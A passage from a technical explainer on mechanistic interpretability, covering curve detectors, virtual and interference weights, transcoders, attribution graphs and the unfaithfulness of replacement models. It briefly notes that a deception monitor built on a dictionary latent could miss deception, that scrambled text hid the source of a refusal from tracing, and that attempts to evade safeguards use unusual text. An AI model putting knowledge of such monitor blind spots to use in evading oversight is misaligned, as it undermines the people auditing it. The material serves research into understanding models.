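The other arguments come from the weights. The layer below contains line detectors and simpler curve detectors. In the grid of weights connecting a simple curve detector to a full one of the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero. The full detector therefore fires when there is a piece of curve with the right slope at each point along the arc. The weights from simple detectors of the opposite orientation are negative at the same points.

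Suppose there are three such points, with weights of 1 for matching pieces and −1 for opposing ones, and a bias of −1.5. A full curve gives 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the neuron fires. A single matching piece gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it does not fire. The next detector in the family has the same pattern of weights, rotated. Later neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other shapes that contain curves.

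### The hand-written replacement

The team then tested this account by building curve detectors from scratch. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares these artificial neurons with the natural ones. Both responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way across a range of radii and orientations, but the artificial neurons handled colour and texture less well.

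The program contained only what the researchers could state as rules, so if their account had left out something essential, the artificial neurons would not have detected curves. The match therefore shows that the algorithm they described is enough to detect curves. It doesn't show that InceptionV1 does nothing else, because the real detectors also have many small weights whose role the researchers did not understand. Matching the real detectors on drawings is also easier than replacing them inside InceptionV1. For the network to still classify photographs well, the artificial neurons would have to work as inputs to every later neuron that relies on curves.

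Few features are this convenient to rebuild. Curves are easy to draw at a known radius and orientation, the detectors are only a few layers from the pixels, and the same explanation, rotated, covers the whole family. Even so, the team spent months on work it had expected to take a week. Interpreting a weight also requires knowing what the neurons at both ends detect, and in 2020 Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* calls the idea that each neuron stands for one feature mostly true of InceptionV1 but "at best only slightly true for transformers". The 2026 work on neurons suggests that this judgment was too pessimistic, but most researchers held it for years and so had little reason to attempt a rebuild.

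Other researchers have reproduced parts of these findings. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a vision transformer in which line detectors combine into a curve detector, which then helps to form a more complex detector. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find more curve detectors in InceptionV1, at orientations that the neurons cover poorly. *Structuring Sparsity* covers all the orientations with one block and treats the large number of separate latents as an artifact of the dictionary.

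The hand-written circuit can't show whether there are ten units, dozens or one, because the weights rotate with the orientation and the same rule could generate any number of detectors. Its success is stronger evidence for the algorithm than for neurons as the units.

### Virtual weights

InceptionV1's curve detectors take their input almost directly from the layer below. In a transformer, two units may be many layers apart, so researchers compute virtual weights between them. If the earlier unit writes along direction d and the later one reads along direction e, the virtual weight through the residual stream is the dot product e · d. If the path goes through a matrix M, such as the product of an attention head's value and output matrices, the virtual weight is e · (Md). These formulas work for neurons, latents or any units that read and write along fixed directions.

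Superposition spoils this simple picture. Take the three features that share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, and suppose that the network only has to pass each feature on unchanged. These are the virtual weights:

| | To feature 1 | To feature 2 | To feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| From feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| From feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

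The negative weights in this table serve no purpose and exist only because the features' directions overlap, though a reader might take them to mean that each feature suppresses the other two. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. The network does compute with them, but they don't improve its loss and may make it worse.

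One definition of interference is the difference between the actual weight and the weight that an ideal network with enough room would have. Another approach is to remove each virtual weight in turn and see whether the loss rises. Both require too much computation for a large model. A dictionary with 30 million latents has 900 trillion possible pairs.

Ignoring small weights takes less work, and it works for the three features. It also worked fairly well in a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions. When the researchers trained a second copy from a different random start, the useful weights were large in both networks, while the interference weights in one had no relation to those in the other. But in a toy network that had to combine features instead of just passing them on, useful weights and interference weights were often the same size. The base64 latent that Bricken and colleagues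 studied has the same problem. Olah and colleagues therefore suggest also considering how often a connection has any effect when the network processes real inputs, and how large that effect is on average. Anthropic's comparison of the two "green" latents used an adjustment of this kind.

Treating neurons as the units doesn't remove the difficulty, because their outputs still share a crowded residual stream. In a stream of 768 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.036, positive or negative. If 100 unrelated units are active at strength 1, their combined effect on a later unit is typically about 0.36. A useful connection of 0.3 would be much larger than any one of these unrelated effects, but their sum could still outweigh it.

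Olah and colleagues suspect that people can mostly ignore interference when studying whether a model is aligned, though they are not fully convinced. Caution seems right to me when defending a model against attack, because interference weights may be one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a network. A circuit diagram that omits these weights could leave out the connections an attacker uses.

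### How a thinly spread feature could do any work

Many latents have directions spread over a large number of neurons, which makes it puzzling how an MLP layer could compute them. The layer can compute something new only because its function is nonlinear. But a feature spread over many neurons changes each one only slightly, and over such a small range the function is almost a straight line. *Some additional SAE thoughts* describes this puzzle and offers an answer.

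If a feature of strength s is spread evenly over n neurons, each neuron receives s/√n. Reading the feature back along the same direction after the nonlinear function f gives

√n × f(s/√n)

The table uses GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU.

| Feature | Strength | Input to each neuron | Output if positive | Output if negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On one neuron | 1 | ±1 | 0.84 | −0.16 |
| Spread over 100 | 1 | ±0.1 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
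| Spread over 100 | 10 | ±1 | 8.4 | −1.6 |

On one neuron, positive and negative inputs have very different effects. Spreading the feature over 100 neurons nearly removes the difference, but making the feature ten times as strong restores it completely. In general, a feature spread evenly over n neurons needs to be only √n times as strong. The Arabic-script latent had sizeable weights on 27 neurons, so if it were spread evenly over them, it would need to be about five times as strong.

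Stronger features interfere more, so fewer can be active at once. The signs of the feature's weights on the neurons also matter, because if half are positive and half are negative, the bends cancel and the output is exactly half the input at any strength. This rules out many otherwise available directions, at least if the feature enters and leaves the layer along the same direction, which it doesn't have to do in a real network.

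Someone who regards neurons as the units can answer more simply that each neuron responds sharply to some simpler property, and the latent is a sum of their outputs. The three neurons for "social security" could work this way, in which case no neuron would have to do anything with a tiny input.

It is also possible that no single layer computes the feature. In a small experiment in the same post, a network with several MLP layers learned the right output for each pair of inputs. Its answers improved gradually from layer to layer, and most became correct only near the final layer. If language models build features like this, one layer's weights will explain only part of any feature.

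### Getting past the nonlinearity

Even when a latent depends on one MLP layer, the strength of its connection to an earlier unit varies with the input. Suppose an earlier unit adds 1 to the input of neuron A and subtracts 1 from the input of neuron B, and a latent sums the two neurons' outputs. If the neurons use a ReLU, a small increase in the earlier unit raises the latent when only A is active and lowers it when only B is active.

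A local linear approximation deals with this by fixing the input. Researchers run the model on a particular text and calculate how much the latent would change if each number entering the layer changed slightly. These slopes form a direction in the residual stream. The dot product of this direction with any vector written to the stream earlier estimates that vector's contribution to the latent. The direction's dot products with the token embeddings rank the tokens by how strongly they should activate the latent.

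Researchers tried this in 2024 on a one-layer language model. One latent seemed to fire only on an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, as in computer code. The ranking of tokens confirmed that the latent responds to this pair, but it also unexpectedly included the Hindi character ह, and the latent did sometimes fire on it. This could well be a case of interference, and nobody would have noticed it from the latent's strongest examples. Two attention heads also raised the latent's activation when the surrounding text looked like code or a list.

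The approximation can also mislead. It implied that attention played no part in a latent that fires on "'t", as in "don't", but the latent's activation changed when the researchers replaced the attention output with values from other texts.

Transcoders avoid having to make an approximation at each input. A transcoder latent reads a fixed direction from the stream before the MLP layer and writes a fixed direction after it, and the latents are trained to reproduce the layer's output together. The only nonlinear step is the one that determines whether each latent is active, so the virtual weight between latents in different layers is the same on every text, apart from the rescaling before each layer. Cross-layer transcoders extend the idea with latents that can write to several later layers.

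However, the researcher is now reading the transcoder's weights instead of the network's, and a transcoder can produce nearly the right output through a different computation. Bushnaq and colleagues found that transcoders trained together can learn to compensate for one another's errors. A transcoder's virtual weights also contain interference, because many latents write to the same residual stream.

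### What weights reveal about dictionary latents

Some connections can be interpreted without a dictionary or approximation at the other end, because they link a latent directly to the model's own vocabulary. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared each latent's read direction with the token embeddings and its write direction with the unembedding. One latent in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and other words about cold.

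Liu and Deng called a latent "semantic" if it passed three tests: its ten most promoted tokens had to be spelled alike, the model had to represent those tokens similarly, and the latent's effect had to be concentrated on few tokens. On average across layers, 24.01% of latents passed in Gemma 2 2B and 25.62% in Gemma 2 9B. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set so that half of the latents in one layer, two thirds of the way through the model, would pass each test. In that layer, 12.5% of latents would pass all three tests if the tests were independent, and 50% would if they were identical. The percentages therefore don't show that three quarters of latents are meaningless.

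The pattern across layers is more informative, and it changed little with different cutoffs. In the Gemma models, which use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, semantic latents were most common in the early and late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate matrices, early latents mostly detected particular input tokens, and late ones promoted particular output tokens. By the final layer, over 50% of latents passed the output test.

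Liu and Deng then removed semantic latents and measured how much the score of the token each one promoted most changed. In 88–100% of pairs, the effect was larger than for a non-semantic latent of the same size. This is reassuring but not very surprising, since they had chosen the latents for their direct effect on tokens.

Their results for attention are more interesting because a label probably wouldn't reveal them. They multiplied each latent's output direction by the query and key matrices of the next layer. Some latents strongly affected which tokens a head attended to from the latent's position, and others drew attention to their own token. In the typical pair, removing a latent of the first kind changed the relevant attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison latent. For the second kind, the typical ratio was at least 9. In a few pairs of each kind, the comparison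 latent mattered at least as much. A latent can therefore have a precise function unrelated to promoting words. The method covers only a latent's immediate connections and does not explain how several earlier latents combine to produce it.

### Networks with most of their weights at zero

If an ordinary network's weights are too tangled to read, one can train a network with more readable weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

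For 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that still gave good answers when every other unit was fixed at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. In one task, the model had to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
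2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position.
3. That signal raises the score of the matching mark.

The four main components have 41 connections in all, so someone might have found this circuit without first choosing the task.

Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat. The model did fail on longer lists, as predicted, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

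That is the best evidence so far that findings from sparse models also apply to ordinary ones, though two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with maps called bridges that translate between their activations at each layer. They trained the sparse models and bridges so that the computation still works when part of it runs in one model and part in the other. They call these results preliminary. Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and the team doesn't expect them ever to match the most capable models.

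Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights have a describable purpose. They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model describe those places in a short piece of code. They then restored the weight only where the description applied. A weight passed if this repaired at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25%. The table gives the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed.

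| Model | Same text | Fresh text | Reliably, over ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, ordinary | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so they give the fairest comparison. On the text used to write the descriptions, the ordinary model seemed more than half as interpretable as the sparse one, but most of its descriptions failed the strictest test. Most nonzero weights failed that test even in the sparse models.

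The mechanisms of ordinary models may still be understandable despite the low figures. A mechanism spread over thousands of weights would fail this test at every one of them, which is why other researchers look for parameter components. But reading weights one at a time, which sometimes works in a sparse model, clearly doesn't work in ordinary ones.

### Recognising a feature without the dataset

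If training builds a feature into a network, the weights should contain some trace of it. The post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…* proposes a test of this. Someone receives five real latents and five made-up ones with similar properties, and has to tell which are real using the model but not the dataset. They may try individual prompts.

The post gives the example of a model trained on text that excludes Wikipedia. A dictionary trained on that model's activations could still find a latent for Wikipedia's citation style if the dictionary's training text included Wikipedia. The latent would help rebuild the activations, but nothing in the model's training would have led it to reserve a direction for that style. A similar mistake could matter for safety if a dictionary trained on games produced a latent for strategic deception when the model uses a broader feature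 for power dynamics. A monitor built on that latent would miss deception in other settings.

Toy networks pass this test easily because their weights line up with the feature directions. The curve detectors nearly pass, since the weights beneath them form curves, but the researchers first had to learn what the earlier neurons detect, partly by running images through the network. In a language model, one can start from the embedding and unembedding without running any text. One could apply Liu and Deng's measures to made-up directions as well as to real latents.

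The result would depend on how one made the fakes. Random directions are probably too easy to spot, because even a latent that reflects only the dictionary's training text would point towards a part of the space that the model uses. A latent like the one for Wikipedia's citation style would be harder to spot. If it looked just like the others, comparing weights would not have separated the model's features from those of the dataset, though interference could also be obscuring a real difference.

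## Tracing circuits of features on a given input

The weights show which connections could make a latent fire on any text. On a single prompt, most of those connections have no effect, because a latent affects others only when it is active. Researchers can therefore ask the narrower question of which latents produced a particular answer, and through which other latents.

### Sparse feature circuits

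Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, worked with a small language model, Pythia-70M. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of each layer, and then treated the latents as parts of the model. No autoencoder rebuilds an activation perfectly, so they kept the remainder as well:

activation = contributions of the active latents + a fixed bias + error

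The error is a vector that differs from token to token, and it accounted for 1–15% of the variance. With the error included, the model behaves exactly as it did before. In a circuit, the error appears as an error node, which can affect the answer but has no label.

One of their tasks was subject–verb agreement in sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", which Arora and colleagues later traced with neurons. Let m be the strength of the model's preference for the right verb, measured as a difference in log probabilities. To see how much a latent matters, one could patch in its value from the same sentence with "athletes" and watch m change. Doing this for every latent would take far too many runs, so the researchers estimated the change from a slope:

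effect ≈ (slope of m with respect to the latent) × (patched value − original value)

If the slope is 0.5 and the latent would fall from 3 to 1, the estimated effect is −1. Two forward runs and one backward run give this estimate for every node at once. The estimate was inaccurate in the earliest layers, so the team used slopes at ten points between the two values. They kept every latent and error node whose effect passed a threshold, and selected the connections in a similar way.

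They judged the resulting circuits by two measures. Faithfulness is the share of the preference that survives when every node outside the circuit stays at its average value:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here C is the circuit, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every node at its average. If the preference is 4 in the whole model, 0.5 with everything averaged, and 1.2 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is 0.7/3.5, or 0.2. The test for completeness keeps the circuit's nodes at their averages and lets everything else work normally. The same ratio should then be close to 0 if the circuit contains everything that matters.

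Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the preference, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. This comparison overstates the latents' advantage. The "neurons" included entries of vectors that nobody expects to be meaningful, a choice that Arora and colleagues later criticised. The error nodes also helped the latents, since a single error node carries a whole vector of unexplained activity. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes in the residual stream, performance dropped severely.

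The circuit they interpreted was smaller still, with 86 nodes. It had two routes. One detects whether the subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs. The other carries the same information past the end of the relative clause, with help from latents that detect where such clauses begin and end. This account is sensible, but Shi and colleagues note that the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, which means it explains about a fifth of the model's preference for the matching verb.

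Partial circuits can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data it was only 61.9% accurate, because it had mostly learned to detect gender. A person then read the labels of the latents in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession, which raised accuracy to 88.5% without any new training data.

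### A replacement for the MLP layers

The slopes that Marks and colleagues used are accurate only near one input. Transcoders avoid this problem, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used them to trace circuits through MLP layers. In March 2025, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, extended the approach to Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* points out that the *Circuit Tracing* method and the one by Marks and colleagues both have error nodes and differ mainly in how they learn their latents.

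Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, with a separate output vector for each. Training adjusts the latents so that their combined contributions approximate the real MLP output at every layer, while a penalty keeps most latents inactive. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active on an average token, and its normalised error in reconstructing the MLP outputs was 21.7%.

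The cross-layer design shortens circuits. Models often strengthen the same signal in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path through seven latents that all represented Copenhagen, while the cross-layer version put them all in the first layer.

A replacement model uses the transcoder's output in place of every MLP layer's output. In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still gives about 50% for full replacement.

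How often a replacement model agrees with the original depends heavily on the prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original on 98.7% of tokens, but only on the study's own narrow set of prompts. This result supports using the replacement on those prompts but is weak evidence for using it on others.

A replacement model that is wrong half the time would be a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. At each token and layer, they measure the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output, and add it back as an error node. They also keep the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream fixed at their values from the original run. The local replacement then gives exactly the same output as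 the original, but this isn't evidence that the latents are right, because the error nodes would guarantee a match for any dictionary, even one with random weights.

### Building the graph

Fixing the attention patterns makes the connections between latents linear. A head with a fixed pattern mixes vectors in fixed proportions and multiplies them by a matrix. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold that decides whether a latent is active. The effect of an earlier latent s on a later latent t is therefore

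edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (virtual weight from s to t on this prompt)

The weight is the sum over every path through the residual stream and the attention heads, excluding paths through other latents, which have their own edges. Suppose a latent for Dallas has an activation of 5, a head puts 0.6 of its attention from the final token on the "Dallas" token, and the weight through that head's matrices is 0.5. The edge is 5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 1.5.

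The edges into a latent add up to its input. If a latent that promotes "Austin" receives 2 from Texas latents, 1.2 from latents for capitals, 0.3 from an error node and −0.5 from elsewhere, its input is 3. An attribution graph connects all the active latents, the token embeddings, the error nodes and the likely outputs with such edges. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops at them.

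Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, the researchers take the absolute size of each edge and scale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. Multiplying these shares along a path gives the path's strength, and adding up the strengths of all paths from a node to the output gives the node's influence. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

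Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come directly from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. (It is unrelated to the completeness that Marks and colleagues measure.) Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and that latent gets half its input from the tokens and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.67. It is higher because it counts all of the output's input from the latent as explained, even though half of the latent's own input comes from an error node.

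On one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while ordinary transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports scores of about 0.8 and 0.95 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the best of four designs scored 0.617 and 0.902. These figures come from different models and prompts, so they can't be ranked against each other.

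A high replacement score also doesn't show that the replacement works like the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats the score as a measure of reconstruction and uses "replacement" only for how well the substitute model performs as a whole. The paper argues that the substitute should explain the behaviour on its own and respond to changes as the original does. In its title, it also calls many transcoder latents "neurons in disguise", which would make the two kinds of circuit more alike.

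The last step is to group latents whose differences don't matter for the prompt. In one graph, three latents responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter, D, mattered for the prompt. Researchers put such latents into one "supernode" by hand and draw a simpler diagram of the groups.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could have memorised a link between Dallas and the answer, Austin, or it could first work out that the state is Texas.

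In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which promoted "say Austin". Latents for the word "capital" activated a group of latents for saying a capital, which also promoted "say Austin". The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers labeled and grouped the latents, then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the "say a capital" group, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

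They then made a graph for the same question about Oakland and found a group for California where the Dallas graph had one for Texas. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that are not US states could also change the answer, but some of these swaps needed a stronger intervention.

The swap is good evidence that Claude can use an intermediate representation of the state. If Claude had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have produced California's capital. Arora and colleagues traced the same question through the neurons of a Llama model and found a broadly similar circuit.

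Some of the other confirmations are weaker than they look. With attention fixed, suppressing one latent is almost certain to have the predicted direct effect on the next, because the experiment uses the same weights as the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and regard effects further along as the real test. They also often had to set latents to negative multiples of their normal values, and usually reported the layer where the intervention worked best. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

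They also say that they got satisfying insight from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. The published cases show the method can work, but they are a poor guide to how often it will work on a prompt that someone needs to understand.

### What a graph leaves out

Fixing the attention patterns makes the edges easy to calculate, but the graph then doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. Suppose "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later. The graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the head attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the answer "B" came from the letter B, but not how the model determined that B was correct.

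Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. A head's score for a pair of tokens is a product of two vectors, so one can write each vector as a sum of latents and multiply out the terms:

contribution of a pair = (latent at the attending token) × (latent at the other token) × (weight between them)

If the two latents have activations of 2 and 3 and the weight is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. For the multiple-choice question, the important heads tended to attend to tokens with "correct answer" latents, and more so when the context called for choosing an option. In the other example, some heads responded to latents for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed those latents' effect on the heads' attention to "Sally", the model produced generic names for aunts instead.

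The number of possible routes through attention heads between two transcoder latents grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. The drawback was that the connections through MLP layers became local slopes again. Their method also explains a head's score for one token better than it explains the competition between tokens that decides where most of the attention goes.

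A graph of active latents also leaves out inactive ones, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and latents for familiar people suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" latents are inactive. Comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" revealed these latents, but this method requires knowing which comparison to make, and there are tens of millions of inactive latents to choose from.

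Grouping latents by hand adds a further risk, because even an apparently simple group can be hard to define. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all twelve. A "say during" group found on one prompt may therefore have different members on another. They also tried to group latents automatically, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

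A latent's label can be wrong even when researchers can check every input. For two-digit addition, they can run all 10,000 problems and see exactly when a latent fires. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had labeled a latent as detecting any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Someone who read the graph with the wrong label would have missed a step in the calculation. Ameisen and colleagues expect such mistakes to be worse for subjects like refusal, where nobody can list all the cases.

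Error nodes sometimes hide nearly all of the model's computation. One prompt used scrambled capital letters to ask for a malicious program, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders are likely to do worst on unusual text, and attempts to evade safeguards often use such text.

### Reaching the same answer by another route

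A replacement model with no error could still compute its outputs differently from the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this using a network with hand-set weights. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, and computes whether both a ≠ b and c ≠ d. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines them.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no latents in the second layer. Four latents in the first layer each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote the final answer directly, so the transcoder replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table.

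The training loss favors this because once a latent is active, having it write to more layers adds little to the loss, while a new latent in a later layer would add its own penalty. Even penalties that account for the size of the output vectors usually treat a latent's vectors for all layers as one long vector. Four output vectors of length 1 make a combined vector of length 2, so the penalty for writing to four layers is only twice the penalty for writing to one.

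In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer latents' direct contribution to the answer came from the first two layers. These results fit the explanation, but they are indirect evidence because nobody knows the true circuits of those models.

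One commenter cared about the difference only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the small network on values other than the two used in training. The reply was that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still be different methods. Both points are reasonable. Wrong predictions matter most for monitoring, but finding out whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or looked it up requires knowing which steps it took.

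This bias favours circuits with fewer steps, so it is unlikely to have created the Texas step in the Dallas graph. But it could have created or exaggerated the direct route from Dallas to Austin, which therefore needs separate confirmation.

Ordinary transcoders can also learn mechanisms that the original layer doesn't have. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained one to imitate a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately. One input, with its first three entries at 1 and the rest at 0, made up 5% of the training data. The original layer treated this input like any other, but the transcoder learned a latent specifically for it, because using one latent for the whole pattern is sparser than using three separate ones.

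Olah tried to fix this by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. That removed the memorised latent in the toy case. He doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition would add responses that nobody needs to explain. He calls the work very preliminary.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a partly understood mechanism in GPT-2. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

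Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents, and its replacement model had a token accuracy of 59%. The graph picked out latents that promote larger numbers, without the careful experiments the original study needed. But many of them worked differently from the neurons. The latent with the largest effect on "18" favoured years above 60 almost regardless of when the war began, so it would promote 62 even if the war began in 1790. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted small numbers, which is wrong for this task.

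These narrow latents look like entries in a lookup table, as one would expect from Olah's toy model. Goodfire's procedure may have contributed to this result, because it selected latents from a single prompt, while the earlier study had averaged over many. It also measured each latent's effect in isolation, and several latents might produce the right pattern together. The test shows that the method can find relevant parts of a known mechanism, but not that it would have recovered the mechanism if nobody had known it.

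### The cost of reconstruction error

Researchers often describe the quality of a dictionary by the share of loss it recovers:

(loss with the layer removed − loss with the dictionary) / (loss with the layer removed − original loss)

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, and it rises to 10 when a layer's output is removed and to 2.2 when that output is replaced with the dictionary's reconstruction. The share of loss recovered is then 7.8/8, or 97.5%. This share is high mostly because the model does so badly without the layer. A better measure is how much training it would take to produce a model with a loss of 2.2.

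If doubling the training compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, it takes about 2.75 doublings to get from 2.2 to 2.0, so a model trained with about a seventh of the compute would do as well as the one with the dictionary inserted. The second row uses figures from an online discussion of the problem.

| Layer removed | Original | With dictionary | Loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
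| 10 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 97.5% | about 1/7 |
| 13 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 90.9% | about 1/3,300 |

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders into a model's residual stream usually left the model no better than one trained with less than 10%, or even 1%, of the compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of was 10%, for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) also cites this figure to illustrate the problem. These numbers are for one dictionary in one layer, but tracing a circuit requires dictionaries in many layers.

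The conversion is rough because it depends on how loss falls with compute, which is hard to estimate for a particular model. Some who replied to Bushnaq agreed with the measure but thought dictionaries could still be useful. The Dallas swap supports their view, since some of the transcoder's latents control the answer despite the transcoder's errors. But a dictionary could fail to capture a capability that the model acquires only late in training, and the loss would hardly change.

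Bushnaq suggests that researchers spend time talking to a model with the dictionary inserted, to see what it has become worse at. They can't tell from the loss alone whether the model has lost rare spellings or the ability to recognise a test.

Reducing the error wouldn't necessarily make the graphs readable. Bushnaq imagines a model that represents 1,000 animals in a space of 50 dimensions, where each dimension is an attribute such as size or furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, and others use the size of things, including animals and houses. A circuit that uses size needs a thousand small connections if the graph's nodes are animals, while a circuit about elephants needs fifty if the nodes are attributes.

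Animal nodes and attribute nodes both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but each set makes some of the circuits look messy. A commenter objected that the animals are just combinations of attributes, so the attributes are the real units. Bushnaq replied that a circuit may still read the elephant direction specifically, and a graph made of attributes would hide this. This is one of his reasons for looking in the weights instead.

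### Testing whether a graph describes the network

An experiment based on the Dallas graph could test whether the original model uses the same mechanism as its replacement. If the answer depends on the representation of Texas, researchers should be able to suppress the Dallas latents, hold that representation at its original value, and still get "Austin". If the answer depends mostly on the direct route from Dallas, it should change even when the Texas representation is held fixed. Researchers have to run the experiment in the original model and let attention patterns change in response to the suppression. They should choose the layer and strength of the suppression beforehand.

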